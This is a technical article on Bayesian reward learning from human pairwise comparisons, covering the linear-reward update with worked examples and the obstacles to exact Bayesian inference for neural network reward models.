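# Bayesian Reward Learning from Human Comparisons with Neural Network Reward Models

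## Learning a reward from comparisons, and the exact update for linear rewards

Bayesian reward learning from human comparisons is a group of methods in robotics and machine learning for inferring what a person wants from simple choices. The person picks the better of two items, such as two drives by a simulated car or two answers from a chatbot, and a program called the learner looks for a scoring rule that would explain the picks. Many scoring rules fit, so the learner gives each candidate a probability and revises those probabilities after every pick using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

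The scoring rule matters because an agent will later act on it. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error and tends towards whatever behaviour earns the highest total score, or reward. A designer who writes the reward by hand can easily reward the wrong thing. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes two examples. A simulated robot meant to slide a block across a table learned to slide the whole table, and a simulated car rewarded for high speed learned to spin in circles.

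A person could demonstrate the right behaviour instead of writing down a reward for it, but steering a robot arm with many joints by hand is hard, and people do not always want a machine to behave as they do. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Scoring a single behaviour with a number is also hard, but almost anyone can pick the better of two. Each comparison yields at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration supplies an action at every moment.

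The same method works for text. A person reads two responses to a prompt and marks the better one, the learner fits a reward to these choices, and a language model is then trained to increase that reward. Zhao (2024) teaches the method on a toy robot in *Alignment and Active Learning in HRI*, a lecture on human–robot interaction, and says similar techniques are key to training models like ChatGPT.

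A *reward model* is a function with learned parameters that scores a behaviour or a text, with a higher score meaning it is preferred. In robotics the behaviour is usually a *trajectory*, the sequence of states a robot passes through and the actions it takes. A *comparison*, or query, is a pair of items that the learner shows to a person, who says which is better. The *prior* is the probability distribution over reward functions before any answers, and the *belief*, or posterior, is the distribution after the answers so far.

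### How likely is an answer?

A choice becomes evidence only with the help of an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption is the *Bradley–Terry likelihood*, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, as *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) notes. If R is the person's true reward function, then

P(person picks A over B) = σ( β · [R(A) − R(B)] ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

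The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When A and B have the same reward, the probability of picking A is 0.5. As A's reward rises further above B's, this probability approaches 1 but never reaches it.

The temperature factor β, which Bıyık and co-authors call the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably the person's choices follow their own reward. If A is better by one point, the person picks A 88% of the time with β = 2 and 62% of the time with β = 0.5. With β = 0, the reward has no influence on the choice. With a very large β, the person almost always picks the option with the higher reward.

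Roboticists call the same formula the Boltzmann-rational model, and it extends to choices among more than two options. It assumes that people often make mistakes when options are nearly equal in reward and rarely when they are far apart. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, cites support for it from neuroscience and psychology. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, call the assumption limiting and cite a detailed critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, but still use it to simulate human answers.

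They also try an alternative in which the item with the higher reward always wins. They argue that this may suit answers from a language model, since researchers developed the Bradley–Terry model for humans. Each answer then becomes a hard constraint, and an off-the-shelf optimiser looks for a reward that satisfies all of them. A single mistaken answer permanently rules out the true reward, whereas under the logistic formula it only makes the true reward somewhat less likely, and later answers can correct for it.

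### Two reasons an answer can be hard to predict

The next answer can be hard to predict because the learner does not yet have enough evidence to tell which reward function is right. More answers reduce this *epistemic uncertainty*. The person may also be torn between the two options, and this *answer noise*, also called aleatoric uncertainty, would remain even if the learner knew the reward function exactly.

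Bıyık, Losey and co-authors give an example of two questions whose answers are equally hard to predict from the belief, though only one is informative. A car needs to learn how fast its owner likes to merge, and its prior is uniform from 20 to 30 miles per hour. It could ask whether the owner prefers merging at 24.9 or 25.1 mph. A noiseless answer would cut the range in half, and the belief puts the answer at fifty-fifty. But no passenger can feel the difference, so the answer is almost pure noise. Asking about 21 versus 29 mph splits the range at the same point, and the belief is again fifty-fifty, but most people have a preference between these speeds, so the answer helps the car learn which half of the range is more likely.

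There is an exact way to write this down. Entropy, written H, measures unpredictability in bits: a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. For a given comparison,

epistemic part = H(answer, given the belief) − average of H(answer, given w),

where w stands for one particular reward function and the average runs over the belief. The term after the minus sign is the answer noise, the unpredictability that would survive even if someone revealed w. Suppose the learner shows the same trajectory twice. Every candidate reward predicts a coin toss, both terms equal 1 bit, and the epistemic part is zero, as it should be.

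A learner that stores only one best-fitting reward function can predict that an answer is close to a coin toss, but it cannot tell whether the person is torn or the evidence is missing. This is one reason to keep a full belief over reward functions. The learner can then focus its questions on the aspects of the reward that the evidence has not yet settled, which *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) calls under-specified.

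The other reason is caution. An agent that optimises a single fitted reward treats its estimate as certain, so it will enter situations that no comparison tested. With a belief over reward functions, a designer can check how a planned behaviour scores under every reward function that is still plausible. Brown, in a dissertation on learning rewards from demonstrations, uses a Bayesian belief in this way to compute high-confidence bounds on a behaviour's performance when the true reward is unknown. Brown also reports that the method needs little data but requires too much computation in complex, high-dimensional tasks, a problem that recurs with richer reward models.

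### The linear case

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) began the modern version of the method. The researchers wanted to learn a car's reward function without asking people to demonstrate or score aggressive manoeuvres. Their system synthesised pairs of driving trajectories, asked a person to choose between them, and maintained a distribution over possible rewards. It selected each pair to remove as much of that distribution as possible, a criterion called volume removal. In a simulated driving domain, this found the desired reward faster than versions that did not choose their questions. The researchers then ran a study with real people.

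The assumption that makes the whole scheme work is that the reward is linear. A designer first lists a handful of *features*, measurable properties of a trajectory. The reward of a trajectory ξ is then a weighted sum,

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ),

where Φ(ξ) is the list of feature values, added up along the trajectory, and w is the list of weights. The designer supplies Φ. The learner has to find only w.

In Zhao's toy example, a robot crosses a grid with a snack, a puddle and a finish line. Its features are the number of snacks it collects, its distance from the puddle, its distance from the finish and the number of steps it takes. The person's hidden weights on these features are 5, 2, −1 and −1, which fully describe what the person wants in this grid world. The person strongly values snacks, values distance from the puddle less, and mildly dislikes the robot being far from the finish or taking extra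 steps.

Now put two trajectories side by side. The difference in their rewards is w · Φ(A) − w · Φ(B), which equals w · ψ, where ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B) is the *feature difference*. Nothing else about the two trajectories matters to the update. The likelihood of an answer becomes

P(A over B | w) = σ( β · w · ψ ),

and Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new belief in w ∝ P(answer | w) × old belief in w.

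The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The entire learning step is to multiply and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

### A worked example

Suppose a car has two features, speed and passenger comfort, and there are only three candidate weightings: speed-only (1, 0), balanced (0.7, 0.7), and comfort-only (0, 1). Each starts with a probability of one third, and the temperature factor β is 2.

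In the opening comparison, drive A is one unit faster and one unit less comfortable than drive B, so ψ = (1, −1). The person picks A. We can now compare how well each candidate explains that choice.

- For the speed-only candidate, w · ψ = 1, and σ(2 × 1) = 0.88.
- For the balanced candidate, w · ψ = 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, and σ(0) = 0.50.
- For the comfort-only candidate, w · ψ = −1, and σ(−2) = 0.12.

The priors are equal, so the new beliefs are these likelihoods divided by their sum, 1.50. That gives 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08. The speed-only candidate is now the most probable, and the comfort-only candidate is unlikely but not ruled out.

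In the next pair, drive C is one unit faster than drive D but two units less comfortable, so ψ = (1, −2). The person picks D. The probability of this answer is only 0.12 under the speed-only candidate, which favors C. It is 0.80 under the balanced candidate, where C gains 0.7 points for speed but loses 1.4 for comfort, and 0.98 under the comfort-only candidate. Multiplying each probability by the current belief in that candidate and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives new beliefs of 0.17, 0.64 and 0.19.

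| Candidate (speed, comfort) | Prior | Likelihood of picking A | Belief after one answer | Likelihood of picking D | Belief after two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), speed only | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| (0.7, 0.7), balanced | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| (0, 1), comfort only | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.19 |

The balanced candidate is now the most probable of the three. This makes sense, because someone who will give up one unit of comfort for one unit of speed, but won't give up two, probably cares about both.

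The middle of the table also shows how relying on a single best guess can lead to overconfidence. After the first answer, the best guess was the speed-only candidate, which gives an 88% chance that the person picks C. Averaging over all three candidates, weighted by their probabilities, gives only 58%. The person picked D. One example can't show how the two methods compare on average, but it does show that a point estimate is overconfident because it ignores the other candidates, which here held 41% of the probability.

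Under the no-mistakes assumption, the same two answers would have given the balanced candidate a probability of 1, because picking A rules out the comfort-only candidate and picking D rules out the speed-only candidate. But one careless answer to the next question could then rule out the balanced candidate too, leaving none.

### From three candidates to a continuum

Real weights can take any value, not just one of three, so the belief is a smooth distribution over a space with one dimension per feature. A computer could lay a grid over that space, but with 100 values per weight, four features already require 100 million points, and each additional feature multiplies that number by 100.

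So researchers approximate the distribution by drawing a collection of weight vectors, with more of them where the belief is high. The standard tool is *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk with a rule for accepting steps. The walk starts at some weight vector and proposes a small random move. If the new point has a higher score, meaning its prior probability times the likelihood of the answers, the walk moves there. If the score is lower, the walk moves there with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one, and otherwise stays put and counts the old point again.

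In the worked example after one answer, a proposed step from the balanced candidate to the speed-only candidate is always accepted, since 0.88 is greater than 0.50. A step from the balanced candidate to the comfort-only candidate is accepted with probability 0.12 / 0.50, or about one time in four. Over many steps, the walk visits each region in proportion to its probability. The rule uses only ratios, so the sum that rescales the belief to 1 cancels out. In a continuous space, that sum is the part that takes the most computation.

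Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, draw 1,000 weight vectors this way, using an adaptive version of the walk that tunes its step sizes as it runs. Nearly the same set-up is still used. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, use a uniform prior and the adaptive walk, then take contrasting weight vectors from the belief, plan the best trajectory for each, and show the person pairs of these trajectories. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) describes a belief even more like the table above. It is a list of weight vectors, each with a probability that is updated after every new answer.

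The update rule is exact, but the samples only approximate its result, with an error that shrinks as one draws more of them. To speed up the walk, Bıyık and Sadigh also replace the logistic likelihood with min(1, exp(w · ψ)) when the person picks A. This function equals 1 for every candidate that scores A at least as high as the alternative, and falls off exponentially for the rest. Applied to the opening answer in the worked example (with the factor of 2 kept inside the exponential), it gives beliefs of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, where the logistic formula gave 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08. The balanced candidate, which gave the two answers equal odds, gets as much credit as the speed-only candidate, which predicted the answer. The replacement changes the model of the person, though the effect probably becomes small over dozens of comparisons in most tasks.

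With simulated people the true weights are known, and the common way to score the belief is the cosine between the true weight vector and the average of the belief, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. This score can be close to 1 even when the belief is still spread over several candidates. Suppose the balanced candidate is the truth in the worked example. After two answers the average weight vector is (0.62, 0.64) and the cosine is above 0.999, but more than a third of the belief is still on the speed-only and comfort-only candidates. The work on teacher-guided learning therefore computes each candidate's cosine with the true weights and averages these over the whole belief, which gives about 0.9 here and reaches 1 only when no doubt remains.

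### Why the linear case is easy

Five conveniences hold this together, and a neural network reward will take most of them away.

Linear rewards have few weights, and a random walk explores a space of four or ten weights quickly. In a study by Palan and colleagues, which used demonstrations as well as comparisons and formed the prior from the demonstrations, people taught a seven-joint robot arm a reaching task in about half an hour.

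Before the first question, someone has already chosen the features, such as speed and comfort, and written code to measure them. The comparisons are needed only to learn the trade-offs between the features.

If the prior is flat over a ball, the belief over w has a single peak and no isolated pockets where a random walk could get stuck. This is because the logistic likelihood is *log-concave*, meaning that its logarithm, as a function of w, bends downwards everywhere. Multiplying likelihoods adds their logarithms, and a sum of downward-bending curves also bends downwards. After a rescaling step, a random walk can draw a sample from any log-concave distribution with computation that grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of dimensions, which is practical for ten weights but not for a million.

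The vectors w and 3w rank every pair of trajectories identically, so rankings alone do not determine the length of w. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) limits that length to at most 1 and omits β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. Palan and co-authors call a uniform distribution over this unit ball a very natural prior for someone who knows nothing yet. The prior is still a convention, and it works because the space of weights is small and its geometry is simple.

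The order of the answers does not affect the final belief, because it is proportional to the prior times the product of all the likelihoods. Had the person in the worked example compared C with D first, the beliefs would have passed through 0.06, 0.42 and 0.52 and still ended at 0.17, 0.64 and 0.19. A learner can update on answers one at a time, in batches of ten as Bıyık and Sadigh do, or from several people at once if they share the same preferences. This assumes that earlier pairs do not influence how people judge later ones. Tired or bored people may well violate this assumption, and then the product is no longer the right formula.

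### What the linear assumption is for

The linear reward seems to be a convenience in this literature rather than a claim that human preferences really are weighted sums of a few features. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) presents a software library that puts the main methods of this kind under one notation, covering the belief update, the sampling, and several rules for choosing questions. A footnote describes its linear reward as "a common assumption to make the Bayesian learning approaches tractable." Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) give much the same reason, saying that their procedure for choosing questions needs a linear reward.

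Language models can now write the features. In one system, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss a task such as setting pandemic lockdown rules and write a small set of features as Python functions. The system then creates imaginary trajectories by drawing feature values at random from plausible ranges and asks for comparisons between them, so it never has to run a policy in the real environment. Across lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving, the resulting rewards matched the true ones more closely than rewards that a language model wrote directly. The designer no longer has to write the features, but the learned reward still depends on them. If the conversation misses a feature that people care about, more comparisons will not add it.

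A linear reward model can predict preferences poorly when its features don't match what people care about. In a mini-golf experiment in Bıyık's thesis, a robot could hit a ball towards any of eight targets, which each user ranked differently. Under a linear reward, the best shot always lies near a corner of the region the robot can reach, so the linear learner kept choosing queries about shots at the edges and could not represent a preference for a target in the middle. After 15 comparisons each, a more flexible model, a Gaussian process that puts a distribution over reward functions instead of over a few weights, predicted people's choices significantly better than the linear model.

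A neural network would be the obvious way to get that flexibility at scale, and Bayes' rule applies to one in principle. The thesis allows for neural network rewards, but its experiments mostly use linear rewards because Bayesian learning becomes infeasible as the number of parameters grows.

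## Why neural network rewards have no exact update

Suppose the passenger in the worked example, whose car has features only for speed and comfort, also cares about the gap to the car in front. If this passenger compares two drives with the same speed and comfort but different gaps, the feature difference ψ is zero, so every weight vector gives either answer a probability of 0.5. Even if the passenger picks the wider gap fifty times, the belief over w will not change.

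A neural network reward model takes the raw description of a behaviour (positions and velocities, camera images, the words of a text) and learns its own features from the answers, so it can detect the gap as long as it appears somewhere in the input. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, note that researchers have not widely adopted Bayesian methods for such models. The obstacles are partly the amount of computation required and partly the shape of the belief.

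### An integral over every weight

Write θ for all the weights of the network and D for the answers so far. Then

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ.

The denominator averages the likelihood over every possible setting of the weights. With three candidate weightings, it was a sum of three terms. For a neural network, it is an integral over all the weights, which number in the thousands in a small robotics model and the billions in a language model, and no formula gives its value.

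A random walk avoids computing the denominator here too, but it moves slowly when the network has a million weights. Nearly every random direction makes the fit worse, so the walk has to take tiny steps, and at each step the learner must run both items of every past comparison through the network. Prediction also requires an integral, because it averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the whole posterior. A sampler approximates that integral by averaging over a finite set of draws, each of which is a full set of network weights.

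Better samplers follow the gradient, the direction in which the fit improves fastest, but computing it exactly requires every data point at every step. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) proved that a modern sampler using small random batches of data settles on the wrong distribution if the batch noise is larger in some directions than in others. Rescaling each weight by its estimated noise cut the error from 0.50 to 0.06 on one ten-dimensional test, compared with 0.0001 for exact gradients. Exact gradients are practical for a robot that has asked sixty questions, but usually not for a language-model reward model with many thousands of comparisons.

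### Peaks that disagree

The posterior for a neural network reward may not have the single smooth peak it had for linear rewards, even when the reward has only one unknown parameter. This makes the amount of computation needed a bigger problem.

Let x be a car's sideways position on a two-lane road, with −1 the middle of the left lane, 1 the middle of the right lane and 0 the line between them. Suppose the reward is a bump around one favourite position c,

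R(x) = 4 · exp(−4(x − c)²),

with c uniform between −2 and 2 and β = 1. The person gives two answers: 1 beats 0, and −1 beats 0. Both are what any sane passenger would say, since nobody likes straddling the line. Multiplying the two Bradley–Terry probabilities gives the likelihood of each c.

| c | R(−1) | R(0) | R(1) | P(1 beats 0) | P(−1 beats 0) | Likelihood of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
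| −1 | 4.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 4.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 4.00 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The posterior has two peaks, just outside the lane centres at about c = 1.15 and c = −1.15, and a deep valley between them. By symmetry its mean is c = 0, the worst hypothesis in the range, which rewards driving on the line. Only about 1% of the posterior probability lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

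Several standard methods work poorly here. An optimiser that starts at c = 0.2 climbs to the right-hand peak, and one that starts at −0.2 climbs to the left-hand peak. Both find a good fit, but neither run shows that the other peak exists. A random walk with small steps has to cross the valley to get from one peak to the other, and the probability of accepting a move from a peak to the valley floor is about 1 in 1,300. A Gaussian around either peak leaves out half the belief.

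Averaging the reward functions, rather than c, works. The mean of the c = 1 and c = −1 rewards is 2 in each lane and 0.07 on the line. This function agrees with both answers, but no single value of c produces it.

The problem arises because c is inside the exponential, just as most weights of a neural network are inside some nonlinear function. Linear weights only multiply the features, which is why their posterior had a single peak. *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) uses a network with one hidden layer of two neurons as a test case because even this small network's posterior has several peaks.

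### Peaks that agree

Many of the peaks in a network's posterior are duplicates of one another. Take the reward R(x) = a · tanh(bx), where tanh is an S-shaped curve through the origin. Because tanh(−bx) = −tanh(bx), the settings (a, b) = (2, 1) and (−2, −1) give the same reward for every x. With a symmetric prior, if the posterior has a peak at one setting, it has an equal peak at the other. The average of the two settings, (0, 0), scores everything zero. But a learner that finds only one peak loses nothing, because the other represents the same reward function.

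Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the function unchanged. The reward models in Zhou and Biyik's main experiments have two hidden layers of 64 units, so about 10^178 orderings of the neurons give the same reward function. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi showed in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) that the posterior is an equal mixture over such reorderings. When they trained a two-neuron network 10,000 times and plotted the output weights, the main peak appeared twice, as mirror images.

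Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and set negative ones to zero, have a continuous version of the same redundancy. Multiplying the weights going into a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so a whole curve of weight settings gives the same function. A normal prior favours small weights, so it should single out one point on each curve. Laurent and colleagues checked this on a network of 392 parameters trained with the penalty equivalent to that prior, and training never reached that point. *From Global to Local* (2025) argues more broadly that changing the weights in many directions hardly alters the posterior density, and criticises the common picture of these posteriors as isolated Gaussian hills.

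The number of peaks in weight space is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain the learner should be, which depends on whether different peaks rank behaviours differently. Some do. Laurent and colleagues found that separately trained networks can end in peaks that are not copies of one another, which is the reason to use an ensemble to reach several of them.

### A simple prior on weights is an odd prior on rewards

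The flat prior over the unit ball was easy to interpret. The usual prior for a network, an independent normal distribution on every weight, is not neutral, even though it looks as neutral as the flat prior.

The network R(x) = a · b · x has two layers with one weight each. If both weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the slope a · b falls between −0.1 and 0.1 about 22% of the time. If the slope were a single such weight, it would fall in that range about 8% of the time. Adding the second layer therefore makes it nearly three times as probable, before anyone has answered a question, that the person barely cares about x, even though nobody intended that change.

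The effect can be drastic in larger networks. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) drew weights from a standard normal prior for tanh networks of two, four and eight layers, and found that the resulting functions flattened towards horizontal lines as depth grew. Used as a prior over rewards, this amounts to assuming that the person is indifferent between nearly all options.

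Adjusting the width of the prior does not reliably fix this. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, varied that width for an image classifier. The width completely determined how confident the networks were before training but had almost no effect on their confidence afterward. Part of the reason may be specific to images, because image classifiers are commonly trained on altered copies of each picture, which weakens the evidence. Still, a designer who widens the weight prior because they expect strong preferences cannot count on the posterior to reflect that expectation.

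An alternative is to state the prior over functions and translate it into weights. Marek and colleagues call this a difficult problem with no simple solution, and when other researchers applied a standard prior over predictions directly to the weights, the resulting distribution was not valid. Tran and colleagues avoid the translation by tuning the weight prior until the functions it generates resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process. This works fairly well, but the designer still has to choose the Gaussian process. Similarly, *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, a 2025 paper on drug design, trains a network to imitate such a reference process because it is ambiguous which functions a prior on weights induces.

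Reward learning is more vulnerable to a poor prior than most uses of neural networks. The prior keeps a fixed strength while the likelihood's influence grows with every answer, so a poor prior does the most harm when data are scarce. A robot's owner, for example, may answer only a few dozen questions.

### Nothing small to carry forward

In principle, a learner with a neural network reward can use its current posterior as the prior for the next answer and discard each answer after using it. This requires a posterior that can be evaluated at any setting of the weights, and a set of sampled networks does not provide one. The learner can reweight the samples it has, but they do not show how probable a new setting is.

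A Gaussian would be a compact summary, but its covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of weights. A network with 5,000 weights needs 25 million entries, and one with a billion needs 10^18. A single Gaussian also covers only one peak, as the two-lane example shows.

In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) tested whether a richer summary of the posterior would be enough. They trained a network with ten hidden units on five small classification tasks, one after another. After each task they drew high-quality posterior samples, fitted a mixture of Gaussians to them, and used the fit as the prior for the next task. The network still forgot the earlier tasks. The same network reached perfect accuracy when trained on all five together, so a suitable posterior existed but the sequential updates failed to find it. They attribute the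 failure to the fitted density, which lost probability in regions of weight space that later tasks needed. A more flexible density model was too unstable to use.

Even a network with ten hidden units has no exact update, so the standard practice is to keep every answer and refit. The four methods Zhou and Biyik compare with their own all do this after each new comparison, to avoid forgetting the old ones. One of them samples only the last layer of the network and still needs more than a thousand steps per answer. Zhou and Biyik's method updates on the newest answer alone, which requires giving up the exact posterior.

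### Features that move

The outputs of a network's last hidden layer serve as the features Φ, and the final layer supplies the weights w. If Φ stayed fixed, everything from the linear case would carry over to w. But training changes Φ as well. An answer about merging speed can change the features of a drive the person judged twenty questions ago. The ψ for that earlier question then changes too, so the update the learner made with the old ψ is no longer correct for the current features.

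*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit in which the features stay fixed. If every layer becomes infinitely wide while the dataset stays the same size, the network becomes a Gaussian process whose measure of similarity between inputs depends only on the architecture. This Gaussian process is far easier to update, but it describes networks in use poorly. Their width is typically not large compared with the number of data points, and their ability to adapt their features may be the source of their advantage over fixed-similarity methods. The infinite-width version therefore loses much of what made a network attractive to someone whose hand-written features had failed.

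### What samplers have found in real posteriors

Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how much this matters in practice in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, which sampled the posteriors of modern networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method gives the weights a random push, lets the slope of the posterior steer them for many steps, and then records a sample. Given unlimited time, it reaches the true posterior. For a mid-sized image classifier, one sample took 70,248 steps, each requiring a full pass over the training data, while ordinary training takes a few hundred passes in all. The group used 512 of Google's TPU chips and made more than 60 million passes in total.

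The resulting predictions beat those of standard training and of ensembles on ordinary test data. They also changed little with the width of the weight prior, which eases the worry about priors, although these networks were trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples rather than a few dozen. On shifted data, such as corrupted images, the Bayesian networks did surprisingly badly. This is a particular concern for reward learning, because an agent that optimises a reward moves into situations the comparisons did not cover.

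Izmailov and colleagues checked whether their sampler had reached the posterior by comparing separate runs, using a statistic that is close to 1 when the runs agree. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on the image task and 98% on a film-review task. For the weights, most values were fine but some were very large. Symmetry could explain the large values, since runs can sample different weights that compute the same function. But the runs could also be sampling the right kinds of solution in the wrong proportions, in which case their predictions would match each other but not the true posterior's. Izmailov and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee convergence. In simulations by Baglioni and colleagues, the sampling history of networks more than about five layers deep can look settled while the sampler is stuck in a state that it may take exponentially long to leave.

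Sampling has since become much faster. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, report that when each run starts from a well-trained network, sampling takes about as long as the training did, instead of 10 or 100 times longer. Their examples range from 11 million to 218 million sampled weights. On the largest, a fine-tuned language model, sampling raised the score for spotting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, while the loss on English text got slightly worse. The paper advocates sampling, and starting from a trained network mostly helps the sampler explore the region around that network, so the speedup does not show that the sampler has covered the posterior. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee convergence at this scale.

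Sampling also adds computation at prediction time, because each prediction needs a pass through every sampled network. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this takes up to 1,000 times as much computation as a single network. That factor matters more here than in most applications, because a reward model has to score very many behaviours while an agent trains against it. For models with billions of weights, Sommer and Rügamer consider full sampling infeasible for most practitioners and suggest sampling a small part of the network and freezing the rest.

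## What comparisons leave undetermined

Even with exact sampling from the posterior over a neural network reward, some uncertainty would remain no matter how many comparisons people answered. If two reward functions give every answer the same probability, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor after each answer, so the ratio between them never changes from the prior. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions comparisons can never distinguish. They point out that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the answers leads to the same result in use.

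### Constant offsets

The Bradley–Terry likelihood depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B), so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change its predictions. With text, people compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant C(x) to the rewards for each prompt x fits the comparisons equally well. This doesn't affect an agent's choice among responses to one prompt, since they all get the same constant.

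The constants do matter to a learner that measures its uncertainty by how much several reward models disagree. Suppose the two members of an ensemble score the same pair of responses as follows.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Difference | P(response 1 preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Member 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Standard deviation | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The members make identical predictions about what the person prefers, yet the standard deviation of each reward is larger than the gap between the two responses' rewards. If the learner gave each response a range of one standard deviation either side of its mean, then compared the top of one range with the bottom of the other, the estimated chance that the person prefers response 1 would range from 0.6% to 99.99%. The spread in the reward values is only an artefact of the offsets. The members' actual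 disagreement is the spread in the reward differences, which is zero.

Offsets also make cautious rules unreliable. Suppose there is a third response, which member 1 scores 4 and member 2 scores 5.5. A rule that takes the lowest score in the ensemble gives the three responses 3, 1 and 4, so it picks the third, which member 2 ranks last. Subtracting each member's average score on the original pair (2 for member 1, 7 for member 2) changes the lowest scores to 1, −1 and −1.5, and the rule then picks the first response. For this reason, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the minimum and median of an uncentred ensemble meaningless.

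Their remedy is a penalty added to the usual training loss:

penalty = η · average of ( r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) )²,

where y⁺ is the response the person preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and η is a small positive weight. In the example the two sums are 4 and 14, so the squared terms are 16 and 196. Both fall to zero if each member outputs 1 and −1, which keeps the difference at 2. *RewardUQ* (2026), a benchmark of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, applies the same penalty to each ensemble member and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often miss. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, instead require the rewards of all possible actions in a state to sum to zero, which is easy with a short list of actions and hopeless with all possible texts. The penalty acts only on training prompts, so the members' offsets may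 still drift apart on unfamiliar ones. Measuring the spread of differences within a prompt avoids the problem.

In robotics, adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless only while all trajectories have the same length. If every clip lasts 50 steps, adding 1 to each step's reward adds 50 to both totals in every comparison, so their difference stays the same. But if an agent can end its task early, a negative constant will make it finish sooner and a positive one will make it prolong the task.

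### Scale and temperature

The scale of a neural network reward is arbitrary, like the length of w in the linear case, because doubling every reward and halving the temperature factor β changes no prediction. The scale still matters when training trades the reward against something else. Language-model training usually subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model, and doubling the reward has the same effect as halving that penalty.

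A person's choices reveal more about their rewards if they sometimes make mistakes. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of either 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 2 and 3. A person who always picks the better outcome gives the same answers in both cases. A fifty-fifty gamble between the worst and best outcomes has an expected reward of 1.5 in both cases, so an agent should take the gamble in the first case and the sure middle outcome in the second. With Bradley–Terry noise and a known β of 1, the person picks the middle outcome over the worst 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so enough answers will distinguish the cases. Skalse and colleagues warn that identifying rewards this way relies heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise.

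*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets β vary from pair to pair, as it would if people paid more attention to some questions than others, and adds a default, a lean towards one option whatever its reward. The log-odds of a choice are then β times the reward gap, plus the default. A choice frequency of 88% corresponds to log-odds of about 2, which could come from a reward gap of 2 with β = 1, a gap of 0.5 with β = 4, or even a gap of −1 with β = 1 and a default of 3 in favour of the worse option. The paper proves that any reward function can fit the choice probabilities under this model, and concludes that neither a Bayesian prior, a larger network nor more answers of the same kind can recover the reward by itself.

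### Shaping

The reward of a trajectory is a sum over its steps, so comparisons of whole trajectories provide information about the total but little about how it is divided among the steps. Suppose a robot carries a cup from a shelf through a hall to a table, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much. One reward function gives 0 for entering the hall and 1 for reaching the table, for a total of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Another gives 4.5 for entering the hall and −4 for reaching the table, which appears to penalise finishing the job, but its total is also 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9.

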